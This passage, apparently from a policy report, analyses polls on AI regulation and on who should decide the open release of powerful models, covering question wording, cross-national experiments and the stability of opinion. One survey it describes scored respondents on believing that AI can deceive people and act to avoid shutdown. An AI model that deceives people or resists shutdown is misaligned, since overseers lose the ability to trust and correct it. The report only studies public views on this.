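| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (unclear) |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (unclear) | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 (unclear) | 1.6 (unclear) | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 (unclear) | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Lundgren and Tallberg write in their abstract that people generally prioritise safety over innovation. This preference is clear in five of their seven countries. In India and China, which have more people than the other five combined, the result is in the same direction but falls just short of statistical significance. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* (2025), a review by a research centre on AI governance, also found that people in China and India are more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain.

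The Chinese results also suggest that general questions about regulation can mislead, because someone who wants AI regulated may want the government to promote it. Before the experiment, respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7. The Chinese average was the highest, at 5.6, slightly above Britain's 5.5. But British respondents strongly preferred rules for safety, while Chinese respondents were nearly indifferent between safety and innovation.

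The preference for government over companies was strongest in China, where the state already directs AI policy. Some Chinese respondents may also have thought it safer to choose the government, even in an anonymous survey. Brazilians slightly preferred companies, while South Africans and Indians had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to private bodies where the state is less able to govern complex technology. This seems plausible and fits their finding that respondents generally had more confidence in technology companies than in their government, especially in India and South Africa.

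The Indian and South African results are much less precise than their sample sizes suggest. Only 5% of the Indian respondents had a low level of education, so Dynata counted some of their answers up to 17 times. This gives a design effect of nearly 7, so the 2,060 Indian interviews are about as precise as 300 unweighted ones. Online panels in India also miss people who are rarely online, and weighting by education can't fully correct for their absence.

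Within countries, people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety than people with none of these, and more about having the government write the rules, by about 8.5 points in each case. Left- and right-wing respondents differed little. If the better-off are also more likely to answer consultations and advise ministers, officials may hear less concern about safety, and more enthusiasm for government rules, than is typical of the public.

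### From workplaces and war to model release

The experiment did not cover the release of models, whether open or closed. It gave only two options for who would write the rules, and neither was independent experts. Developing rules is also closest to setting standards, not to deciding whether a model is released.

The preference for safety was about the same in policing, war and the workplace, between 12 and 14 points. The preference for government over companies was 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 in war, but there was no clear preference in the workplace. Who people think should decide on release may therefore depend on what they imagine a model doing. A pollster may find little demand for government control after describing an open model as something a small firm can use to cut costs, but will probably find more after describing it as a weapon in the hands of foreign criminals.

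Even the least popular combination, national rules made by companies to promote innovation, got an average rating of about 4.5 out of 7, slightly on the side of support. So people can prefer government rules and still accept companies' rules. Lundgren and Tallberg liken this combination to the American approach, and argue that rules so far from public preferences risk losing legitimacy. The comparison was fairer in December 2025 than it is now, because the Trump administration has since started to control who gets access to the most advanced models.

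### National or international rules

Open releases cross borders, so international rules matter more for them than for most questions about AI. In October 2023, 78% of Britons supported a global AI watchdog, according to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023). But in the experiment, British respondents chose international rules over otherwise comparable national ones only about 53% of the time. This suggests that many Britons who support a global regulator would be just as happy with a British one.

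People in Brazil, Germany, India and South Africa also preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules is therefore lowest in the two countries that produce most of the leading models. This would make an international release authority hard to establish, since it could do little without the American and Chinese governments, and neither is under much public pressure to join. Military AI may be an exception, because the preference for international rules was 5 points there, compared with about 2 in the other two fields, though Chinese respondents still strongly preferred national rules.

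Foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a decision their own governments had no part in. People in other countries might therefore want a say. Some may want an international authority, and others may want more open releases.

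## How much does question wording change the result?

Between about half and nearly nine in ten Americans support outside control of AI, depending on the poll, and question wording explains part of the difference. Nearly all of these questions are about AI regulation or release in general. Nobody appears to have tested different wordings of a question about open release.

### One survey, eight questions

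On 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight different ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, with a margin of error of ±4.2 points (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

The table lists the questions in questionnaire order. Six concerned release in general, while the ones on standards and guardrails did not mention release.

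| What respondents could support | The alternative | Support | Alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts test models before release | Oppose, after arguments on both sides | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| A formal safety review before release | Oppose, after arguments on both sides | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Compulsory government review before release | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
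| More active government review before release | No new review, to help companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| A formal review before wide release, like that for new drugs | Companies test their own models, and the government steps in after problems | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| The government sets safety standards and checks compliance | Companies set their own standards and check themselves | 62% | 24% | 14% |
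| Guardrails against bioweapons and loss of control | No regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| A law making companies test models before release | Oppose, after arguments on both sides | 71% | 13% | 16% |

Every version won a majority, and even the least popular would still have one if its true support were four points lower. So the general preference for oversight does not depend on any one of these wordings. But AIPI wrote all eight, and an opponent of regulation would have written them differently.

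AIPI attributes the range to framing, but the questions also propose different things. In the first, the government's own experts do the testing, while in the last, a law requires companies to do it. Someone who distrusts the government could easily prefer testing by companies, so the 12-point gap may reflect a real difference of opinion about who should test. The first question also described something the Trump administration was already doing. Republicans supported it more than Democrats did, by 65% to 56%, though Democrats were slightly more supportive of guardrails.

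Another complication is that the same people answered all eight questions. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) mentions split-sample experiments, in which different people get different wordings, in its description of its methods, but nothing indicates that it used them for these questions. Its toplines give separate sample sizes for two questions that only some respondents received, but not for these eight, and the web version gives a sample size of 1,007 for all eight.

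People like to be consistent, so an earlier answer can affect a later one. The lowest figure in the table came from the survey's first question about AI. The two highest came from questions near the end, after most respondents had agreed that powerful AI needs an off switch. This pattern may be a coincidence. The 19-point gap between 59% and 78% could come from differences in the policy, the alternative offered, the arguments presented or the question order, and AIPI's results aren't enough to separate these effects.

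### The alternative on offer

The effect of the alternative offered is easier to see, because AIPI also asked voters to compare three policies, two at a time: no regulation, guardrails, and a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%. Depending on which comparison they cited, campaigners could truthfully report that most of these same voters preferred a ban or that most rejected it.

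A forced choice shows which of two options a person prefers, and that may only be the one they dislike less. The three pairings together show more. Anyone who wants the ban most must prefer it to guardrails, so the ban is the first choice of at most 21%. By the same reasoning, no regulation is the first choice of at most 8%. Guardrails must be the first choice of at least

78% + 66% − 100% = 44%

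and at most 66%. At least 42% of voters (63 − 21) chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over guardrails. They make up two-thirds of the ban's apparent supporters, and if AIPI had asked only about the ban and no regulation, nobody could have told them apart from the rest.

Support for banning a local data centre also depended on the alternative offered. 57% chose the ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but only 38% chose an identically worded ban when the alternative came with guardrails. These guardrails included job protections such as retraining for workers, so some people may have chosen them for reasons that had little to do with dangerous models.

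Wording also affects answers about who should be in charge. Voters in AIPI's poll preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. But when Verasight asked who should be "primarily responsible for the safety of AI", companies came first with 43%, followed by the government with 28% and an independent third party with 26%. The third option probably took support from the government, but that can't explain why companies did so much better.

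The word "responsible" may explain it. Someone who says a car maker is responsible for its brakes means that the company must make them work, and may still want somebody else to inspect them. Many of the 43% could therefore have wanted a regulator with the power to block a release.

### What a split-ballot experiment adds

To measure how a phrase affects answers, a pollster has to change only that phrase. A split-ballot experiment does this by randomly assigning each respondent to one of two wordings. The two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a large enough difference in their answers can be attributed to the wording. AIPI, for instance, could have omitted the critics' argument from the first question for half its sample.

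Pollsters can test the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question. Pew Research Center (2026) randomly assigned panellists to one of two forms of the questionnaire in its February 2026 AI survey. But published experiments on AI regulation are rare. Verasight's comparison of "a Senator" with Bernie Sanders, which produced a five-point difference, was about who owns AI companies rather than regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the rule-maker at random, so the small preference they found for government over companies is better evidence than a gap between two separate polls.

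In another experiment, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment before asking their views. The positive messages lowered support for regulation. A favourable impression of AI in one area seems to have made people less inclined to restrict it generally, even though climate has little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Many poll questions also begin with a few sentences about what AI can do, which may affect answers in a similar way.

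The most instructive test of question wording dates from 2023. That March, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing certain large AI systems. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) described the letter to 20,810 American adults, including its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and gave no opposing view. Support for a pause was 69%.

That looks like a loaded question. YouGov then tested the effect of the introduction by splitting a second poll's respondents into three groups. Support was 58% with no introduction, 61% after the case for a pause and 60% after arguments for both sides, so the one-sided introduction made almost no difference. If the second poll had the usual sample of about a thousand people, it could have missed an effect of up to 7 points.

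Later that month, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked a more neutral question, which referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than a thousand and added that others disagreed. Among 2,444 adults, 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. Rethink Priorities thought its wording might explain the lower support. YouGov's experiment makes this less likely, since adding the opposing view had hardly changed the results there.

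The answer scale may have mattered more. A fifth of Rethink Priorities' respondents said they were neutral. Among those who took a side, support was 67% (51/76), compared with 74% (60/81) in YouGov's group that heard both arguments. Excluding the neutral group therefore narrows the gap only from 9 points to about 7, though this comparison uses different denominators. Rethink Priorities also recruited people from Prolific, a website for paid research studies, which may have attracted a different kind of respondent.

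YouGov's own figure also fell from 69% to 61% between its two polls, which had much the same introduction. Rethink Priorities found that 70% of respondents wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, while Monmouth University had found 55% three months earlier with a very similar question. Comparing two polls is therefore a poor way to measure the effect of wording, even when wording is the most visible difference between them.

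### "Not sure", threats and China

Many pollsters leave out a "not sure" option, as Verasight did in its questions on disclosure, testing and blocking. GovAI's review of AI opinion research used a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 2014 to 2023, and only 11% of them offered "don't know" as an answer.

The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) shows how leaving out "not sure" can move people without a view into another answer. Senate Bill 1047 was a Californian bill that would have required developers to test large models for dangers. When asked whether their representatives should vote for it, 47% of Californians said yes, 15% said no and 38% were not sure. Three questions later, the institute asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, without offering "not sure", and 60% chose "just right". Many of the people who had been unsure whether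 to pass the bill must have chosen that answer, probably because it was the least committal one available.

The effect of naming a threat is harder to assess. Four of AIPI's eight questions in June 2026 mentioned weapons or people who might misuse AI as a weapon, and they averaged 69% support, against 65% for the other four. But the question with the least support named cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. If naming a threat raises support, other parts of a question can evidently outweigh the effect.

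Describing the technology itself as threatening may have more effect. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of its respondents expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities did not use that description, and 48% of its respondents expected more good than harm. But it also offered more gradations between good and harm, which gave people who leaned slightly towards good an answer that matched their view, so the description can't explain the whole gap.

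References to China can push answers in either direction. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, first found that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. It then raised the possibility of China leading the world in AI and asked again. Support for limits fell to 50%, and support for rapid development rose to 33%. This wasn't a randomised test, and some people may have changed their answer because being asked twice suggested they should.

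Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a February survey of 1,741 registered voters, also presented falling behind China as a consequence of regulation, and voters still chose rules. The two results are compatible because limits stayed ahead in both. AIPI's June survey is consistent with them too. Its highest opposition on any support-or-oppose question was 26%, for a proposal to share safety standards with other countries, and that question was the one that included opponents' warning that China would carry on without restrictions.

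China appears in these questions as a competitor that benefits if America slows down, but in AIPI's questions about exports it appeared as a customer that America should refuse. A question about open release could use either framing, probably with very different results.

### Agreeing, ticking and the order of questions

The highest figures in AIPI's June survey came from agree-or-disagree statements. For example, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". That is close to the temporary ban, which only 21% chose over guardrails, so at least 61% agreed with the statement without choosing the ban. Those answers weren't necessarily inconsistent, because the guardrails were also meant to keep AI under human control, but a campaigner could easily mistake the 82% for support for a ban.

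Some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, and an agree/disagree question gives them no alternative to choose. GovAI gives an example from July 2023, when AIPI and YouGov asked American voters about self-regulation in two ways. In one question, 82% agreed that technology executives "can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry". In the other, voters chose between government regulation and self-regulation, and 57% chose the government, 18% chose self-regulation and 26% were unsure. A quarter of voters seem to have distrusted the executives but not been ready to put the government in charge.

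AIPI found that 86% agreed there should be a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. AIPI didn't mention open release, so it would be unfair to count the 86% as opponents of it, even though a guaranteed off switch, taken literally, would rule out open release of those systems. The shutdown requirement in the Californian bill covered only copies that the developer held, and 73% supported that too.

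Questions that ask people to rate several bodies separately have a similar weakness to agree-or-disagree questions. In an international survey from October 2022 that GovAI describes, majorities accepted each of four ways to regulate AI: by the government and existing regulators (67%), by a dedicated independent regulator (67%), by industry and government jointly (70%), and by industry alone (64%). When Just Capital asked Americans to pick one body to monitor AI safety, none got more than 23%.

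A tick-list, such as the one in YouGov's British poll about rogue AI, falls somewhere between these formats. Leaving a box empty takes no effort and doesn't mean the respondent opposes that option. A tick-list can show roughly which safeguards people think of first, but it is a bad way to find out who people think should have the final say, because respondents never have to choose which body should prevail when two they ticked disagree.

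Question order can also affect results, as Fox News warns in the notes to its May 2026 AI poll. A question about crime can make people feel less safe when they answer the next one, and a question about jobs can make a regulation seem more expensive. The argument over the Californian bill produced an example of the jobs effect.

### Two campaigns and one bill

In July 2024, AIPI told 1,000 Californians that SB 1047 would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It also told them that supporters worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents argued that the bill would create red tape, drive companies away and hurt small and open-source developers most. Of the respondents, 59% supported the bill, 20% opposed it and 22% were unsure.

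In August, the California Chamber of Commerce backed a rival poll of 1,005 likely voters, conducted by the polling firm Bold Decision. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported that 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral. Opponents led by 18 points, while supporters had led by 39 in the poll a month earlier.

Bold Decision told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency to determine how companies can develop models. Its description also said that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that some people expected companies to leave and take jobs with them. In the question just before this, respondents had read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. The poll gave no argument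 in favour of the bill, and its description of the bill did not mention safety tests or any danger from AI.

When The American Prospect asked about the wording, the Chamber replied that it came directly from the bill's language on penalties. That is a weak defence, because a pollster can choose accurate facts that all favour one side. AIPI's July survey, which covered eight parts of the bill separately, suggests how much the choice of facts matters. The new state body, which Bold Decision had used to describe the bill, was the least popular part, with 53% support, while 67% supported making companies test for catastrophic harm.

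In September, AIPI wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, the policy writer who had favoured openness in the federal consultation and was sceptical of regulating AI. Their question listed the bill's main requirements, including audits and a new state board. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power and harm open-source AI, and then the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

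This is the most credible of the three polls, since each author had a reason to object to wording that favoured the other. The result is close to AIPI's from July, so AIPI's first question was probably less slanted than its critics thought. In the follow-up questions, support fell to 54% against 28% when voters weighed more of the arguments, and to 48% against 33% when they read who was on each side.

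One of the joint questions came close to the issue of open release. Asked which worried them more, 54% chose bad actors using AI for malicious purposes, and 31% chose the concentration of power in large technology companies and closed-source models. Worry about concentration is a reason to favour open release, and worry about bad actors is a reason to oppose it. But the question was only about worries, and a voter worried about bad actors might still not want to restrict open models.

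These polls suggest that arguments against regulation move answers more than arguments for it. YouGov's one-sided case for a pause raised support by about 3 points, while the Chamber's one-sided case against SB 1047 reduced support for the bill from a large majority to a minority, and mentioning China lowered support for limits on AI by 16 points. This is probably because most people already favour caution, so another argument for it adds little. Opinion on open release may be less settled, since 30% of voters had no answer in 2023, and a slanted question could probably move it a long way in either direction.

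### A balanced question about open release

A pollster who wanted to know who should decide about open release could ask this:

> Some companies let people use their AI models only through the company's own website or app. Other companies put the whole model online, so that anyone can download it, change it and run it without the company. After that, neither the company nor the government can take the model back.
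>
> Some people say this is good because it makes AI cheaper and stops a few companies from controlling it. Others say this is bad because criminals can remove a model's safety features and use it to harm people.
>
> Suppose an American company wants to put its most powerful AI model online for anyone to download. Who should have the final say on whether it can?
>
> - The company that made the model
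> - A federal government agency
> - A panel of scientists who work for neither the company nor the government
> - An international body that several countries run
> - Nobody, because the law should forbid this for the most powerful models
> - Not sure

The first paragraph avoids the terms "open source" and "weights" because many people don't know them and "open" sounds like a good thing. "The whole model" is more accurate than "the code", which AIPI used in 2023. "Without the company" also covers people who would rent hardware to run the model.

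The sentence saying that a released model can't be taken back adds information that AIPI's 2023 question left out. It mentions the government as well as the company because some people would see a permanent release as protection against censorship.

The two arguments are about equally long, and each describes a practical consequence and a question of power. Neither mentions biological weapons or China. Someone who thinks biological weapons are the main reason to restrict open models can fairly object that the question leaves out the most important fact. But if one argument described a vivid catastrophe, the other would need an equally vivid benefit to keep the question balanced, and it is hard to think of one that most people would accept as equal.

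The question includes "an American company" because some respondents would otherwise picture a developer in Beijing, over which a federal agency has no authority. "Its most powerful AI model" excludes hobbyists and small models. The result would then apply only to the largest developers, but a question about all models would combine opinions about powerful models and small ones, which many people probably hold separately.

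In a survey question, "final say" means the authority to decide on release. "Responsible" could mean having a duty or being to blame, "trust" prompts people to judge character, and "regulate" could mean only requiring a safety report. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked who should "manage the majority of risks" from advanced AI. That wording allows several bodies to share the work and doesn't show which would prevail if they disagreed. The three options were companies, national governments, and a group that combined treaties with intergovernmental and non-governmental organisations, so people who wanted scientists to decide had no matching option.

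The draft lists scientists as an option and states whom they don't work for, because "independent experts" would be too vague. It doesn't specify who would appoint them, so the pollster should ask respondents who choose that option a second question about it. The draft omits a partnership because partners can disagree, and the question is about what happens when they do. It also omits Congress, which would write general rules rather than judge one company's model. The option to forbid open release altogether is necessary because people who want that would otherwise have to choose whichever body they expected to refuse.

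The survey should show "Not sure" on the screen with the other answers and include it in the published percentages. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly prints the full distribution for each question. The software should reverse the order of the two arguments for half the respondents and shuffle the named bodies. The question should come before any others about AI, so that respondents haven't just agreed that AI is dangerous or good for jobs.

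The pollster should also show the paragraph of arguments to only a random half of the sample. With 2,000 respondents and ordinary weighting, a difference of more than about 6 points between the halves would show that the arguments had changed people's answers. Finally, a supporter and an opponent of open release should agree on the wording before the survey starts, as Ball and AIPI did in California.

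## Do the answers reflect considered views?

People who have never thought about a subject may still answer a poll question about it, even a carefully worded one. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes, and topline results don't separate them from considered views. In the 2023 poll on open-sourcing, 30% of voters said they had no view, but some of the other 70% may not have had one either.

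### Coin tosses and passing thoughts

The classic evidence comes from Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 chose the same side in consecutive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have kept to their positions.

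These people might have changed their minds for good reasons. But if opinions had shifted gradually, a person's second interview should have predicted the third better than the first interview did, and Converse found that the two predicted it equally well. He concluded that some people had firm views and never moved, while most of the others answered more or less at random each time. If a share *s* of people have firm views and everyone else tosses a coin, the share who stay on the same side is

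*s* + (1 − *s*)/2

This comes to 13/20 when *s* is 30%.

Converse's model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, about the roles of government and private enterprise in areas such as housing and electrical power. Converse thought that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. Asking whether a company or the government should decide on the release of an AI model is similar, so many of the answers may not reflect real opinions either.

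The political scientist John Zaller offered a less bleak explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that people rarely have fixed attitudes on specific issues and instead put an answer together from "considerations" when someone asks. In the book's third chapter, he defines a consideration as "any reason that might induce an individual to decide" an issue one way or the other. In his theory, as summarised in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, people average the considerations that are easiest to recall at that moment.

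Suppose a woman knows six reasons against open release and four in favour, and three of the ten come to mind at random when a pollster calls. If she sides with the majority of those three, she will oppose open release 67% of the time. She would give the same answer in two separate interviews only 56% of the time, so she would look much like one of Converse's coin-tossers despite having thought about the subject. Now suppose the question mentions biological weapons, which is one of her six reasons against. That reason is then certain to be among the three, and she opposes open release 83% of the time, even though she has learned nothing new and the pollster has not misled her.

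Both problems probably affect questions about open release. Few people have ever downloaded a model's weights or know anyone who has. Last June, only half of Verasight's respondents had heard of Claude, and a chatbot is a much more familiar kind of product than downloadable weights. Many people also adopt the opinions of politicians they trust on complicated issues, but Republicans would get conflicting guidance on this one. JD Vance defended open-source AI as a candidate, and two years later the administration he serves as vice president was considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Respondents will therefore probably rely heavily on the information in the question.

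### Firm values without technical knowledge

The usual reply is that people can have a view about who should control dangerous products without knowing what model weights are. Someone who can't explain how a drug trial works may still be sure that the manufacturer shouldn't be the only judge of its own drug. She would apply the same principle to an AI company, so calling her answer a non-attitude would be unfair.

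Converse's own findings partly support this. Party loyalty was far more stable than any opinion on policy, and he expected feelings about "big business" to be fairly stable too. He thought people hadn't drawn on those feelings when answering the question on private enterprise because it didn't make clear who would gain from which arrangement. People can need very little information to make the connection. In the 1960 election, nearly everyone learned that the Democratic candidate was Catholic, and this affected the votes of even the least informed Protestants and Catholics. For open release, the equivalent might be a sentence saying that the company can never take the model back.

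In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) defends the core of his theory but concedes that his book neglected important opinions of this sort, which are hard for politicians to shape and for polls to detect. He gives the example of President Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would remove him if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls showed no such depth of feeling. Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right. Public opinion on open release could be similar. A politician who sees weak and changeable answers today might still expect a furious reaction if criminals used a downloaded model to shut down hospitals.

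But the reply works better for closed release than for open release. If a company wants to launch a new chatbot, caution and distrust of the company are both reasons to want an outside check. With an open release, caution is still a reason to want a check, but distrust of large technology companies can be a reason to publish the weights, since this reduces the companies' control. Distrust of the government can be another reason to publish them. A person may hold all three values firmly and still have no settled answer, because she has never had to decide which matters most.

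### The same people, four months apart

Asking people the same question twice is one way to find out whether they have real opinions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, with 1,241 taking part both times. The panel is a random sample of the population. The center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, without mentioning release of any kind.

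The share who answered "too little" rose from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The share who answered "too much" stayed at 8%.

Individuals may have changed their answers even though the totals stayed steady, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If everyone had answered at random, with a 65% chance of choosing "too little" in the spring and a 68% chance in the summer, the totals would have been the same, and about 45% of the panel would have switched into or out of that answer.

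The center did not publish the share who switched, but its margins of error allow a rough estimate. The more often individuals change their answers, the less precisely a panel measures the average change. For the 1,241 people interviewed twice, the margin of error on that change was ±3.7 points, which corresponds to a standard error of 1.9 points (3.7/1.96). With the survey's design effect of 1.67, the share who switched was about

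1,241 × 0.019² / 1.67 = 27%

Roughly a quarter of the panel changed their answer, well above the 3% needed to produce the new total but well below the 45% that random answers would give. Converse's model implies that about 40% of people had a firm view and the rest answered at random. This is probably too harsh, because so few people answered "too much" in either survey that most of those who switched must have moved between "too little" and "about right", a fairly small change. Some also had a good reason to switch, since the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 four days before the second round of interviews began.

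Opinions on some other AI questions were moderately stable. People's answers in the two surveys about whether AI will be good or bad for the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is no relationship. The correlation for how often they used AI was 0.66, so people were about as consistent in their expectations of AI as in reports of their own behaviour, though their behaviour may have changed between the surveys. The figure for expectations covers only 1,089 people, probably because it leaves out those who were unsure in either survey and so had the least settled views.

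Panel members could also change their minds in the same direction. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61% in the same four months, far more than chance would explain. Unlike open release, data centres had become a local issue that people could see for themselves.

In the spring survey, 52% of respondents wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure. By contrast, only 1% were not sure whether the government had done too little. The two questions may have presented the "not sure" option differently, but the gap is so large that many people who want more regulation probably haven't considered which authority should provide it. Questions about who should decide on open releases also require an opinion about which authority should act.

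### What better-informed people think

A survey for the Future of Life Institute suggests that support for regulating AI rises with knowledge of it, rather than coming mainly from people who know nothing about AI. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, so it had an interest in this result. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the survey, which covered 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of ±2.2 points. The questions were about developing AI systems at least as capable as human experts, not about releasing them.

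Respondents judged whether AI could already do tasks ranging from recommending films to running a successful company, and got a score out of 16. The table compares the views of the highest scorers (24% of the sample), the middle group (61%) and the lowest scorers (15%).

| View | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never develop expert-level AI, or only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 71% | 58% | 45% |
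| The risk of human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |

The result is partly a product of how respondents were scored. To get full marks, they had to say that AI can already deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down. People who think AI is dangerous would be more likely to give both answers, even if they had read nothing about it, so the score measures alarm as well as knowledge.

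The row on curing diseases is harder to explain that way. High scorers found both this benefit and the risks more persuasive than low scorers did. The low scorers' responses are what Zaller's theory would predict for people who have few considerations in mind, which suggests that the answers of the least informed 15% are the least settled.

Knowledge also affected whom people wanted in charge of developing advanced AI. High scorers most often chose international scientific organisations, followed by independent scientific ones. Low scorers most often chose technology companies, and some of them may have done so because these were the only organisations on the list that they associated with AI.

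People who used AI often, or who considered themselves experts, were closer to the low scorers. They supported regulation but were more open to a role for companies. Support for unrestricted development was 39% among both daily users and low scorers, and 52% among people who worked in AI. Yet the most popular approach among AI workers was heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. Working with a technology evidently doesn't guarantee consistent views on how to govern it, and it can give people a financial interest in which rules are adopted.

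The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a weaker version of the same pattern in a survey that wasn't sponsored by anyone who campaigns on AI. In the summer, 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little, compared with 70% of light users and 71% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. More contact with AI seems to slightly reduce demand for regulation, but most heavy users still want more regulation.

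None of this shows what people would think of open release if they knew more about it. Many of the computer scientists and engineers who wrote to the government in 2024 favoured openness. They were not a representative group, but they knew about benefits that most survey respondents have never heard of. Greater knowledge could therefore increase support for regulating AI in general while reducing support for restricting open models.

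### A briefing and ten arguments

Pollsters can also inform people before asking for their opinion. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation did this with 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025, and published the full questionnaire in *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The survey took about 20 minutes and covered topics including deepfakes and autonomous weapons, but not open models. Its first proposal concerned AI programs that make decisions about people's lives, such as whether to hire them.

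Respondents first read a description of what AI is, what it might achieve and what had already gone wrong. They then read that the government can regulate a product either after it has caused harm or in advance to try to prevent harm, as it does with new drugs.

The proposal came next. It was essentially the same test for bias, data security and legal compliance that the researchers asked about in 2026. The government or a third party it had verified would run the test, and an AI program that failed "would not be approved for general use".

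Respondents then read five arguments for the proposal and five against it, alternating between the two sides, and rated how convincing each one was. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, compared with 59% to 69% for each opposing argument. The objection most often found convincing was that federal officials would gain too much power over AI and could build their own political bias into the tests.

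Respondents rated the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", and said whether they favoured it. Of the sample, 79% favoured it and 70% rated it above 5. At least 9% therefore supported a proposal they rated no better than tolerable, and these people might be easy to dissuade.

Majorities found all ten arguments convincing, which is a little suspicious. Since 84% were convinced by one of the most popular arguments for the test and 69% by the warning about biased officials, at least 53% must have been convinced by both. Some respondents may have been clicking "somewhat convincing" every time. But respondents distinguished more between the two sides when choosing "very convincing", a rating that 33 to 47% gave to each supporting argument and only 19 to 25% to each objection. People with considered views might also be expected, roughly speaking, to see the force of an objection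 and still reach a decision.

The arguments for regulation were somewhat more concrete than those against it. Supporters could cite a program that had wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, whereas the objections were mostly general claims about innovation, the market and bureaucracy. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), experts from both sides had reviewed the material, so opponents of regulation presumably thought these were their best arguments. Opponents of restricting open models could make more concrete arguments, such as that a hospital using an open model can keep its patients' records on its own computers.

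Support for the test had been 81% in March 2024. The small difference could be due to chance, and the Program for Public Consultation surveyed only registered voters in 2024 but all adults in 2025. As with the Annenberg totals, the similarity doesn't show that individuals kept the same opinion, here because different people answered each time.

A comparison with people who had no briefing is more useful. The Program for Public Consultation reports in a summary of the results that in early 2026 it asked new national samples about its earlier proposals in an ordinary poll. Support for the AI test was 78%, almost exactly the same as after the briefing and the ten arguments. If the ordinary answers had been mostly random, or if people had overlooked serious objections, the two figures should have been further apart. For this proposal at least, an ordinary poll seems a good guide to what Americans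 would think after reading a short briefing and the arguments on both sides.

Some caution is needed because the two surveys took place about six months apart and respondents were not randomly assigned to them. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), the program also chose its 2026 questions from those that had already won majorities in both parties after a briefing, which favours proposals that people find easy to support. A test for hiring software is also much easier to understand than a rule on publishing model weights, because most people have applied for a job.

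### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

In a deliberative poll, people may have to defend their opinions to strangers, unlike when they read arguments alone on a phone. A random sample of people answer a questionnaire, study briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts, and then answer the same questionnaire again. A control group answers both questionnaires without joining the discussions. If opinions change among the participants but not in the control group, the deliberation probably caused the change.

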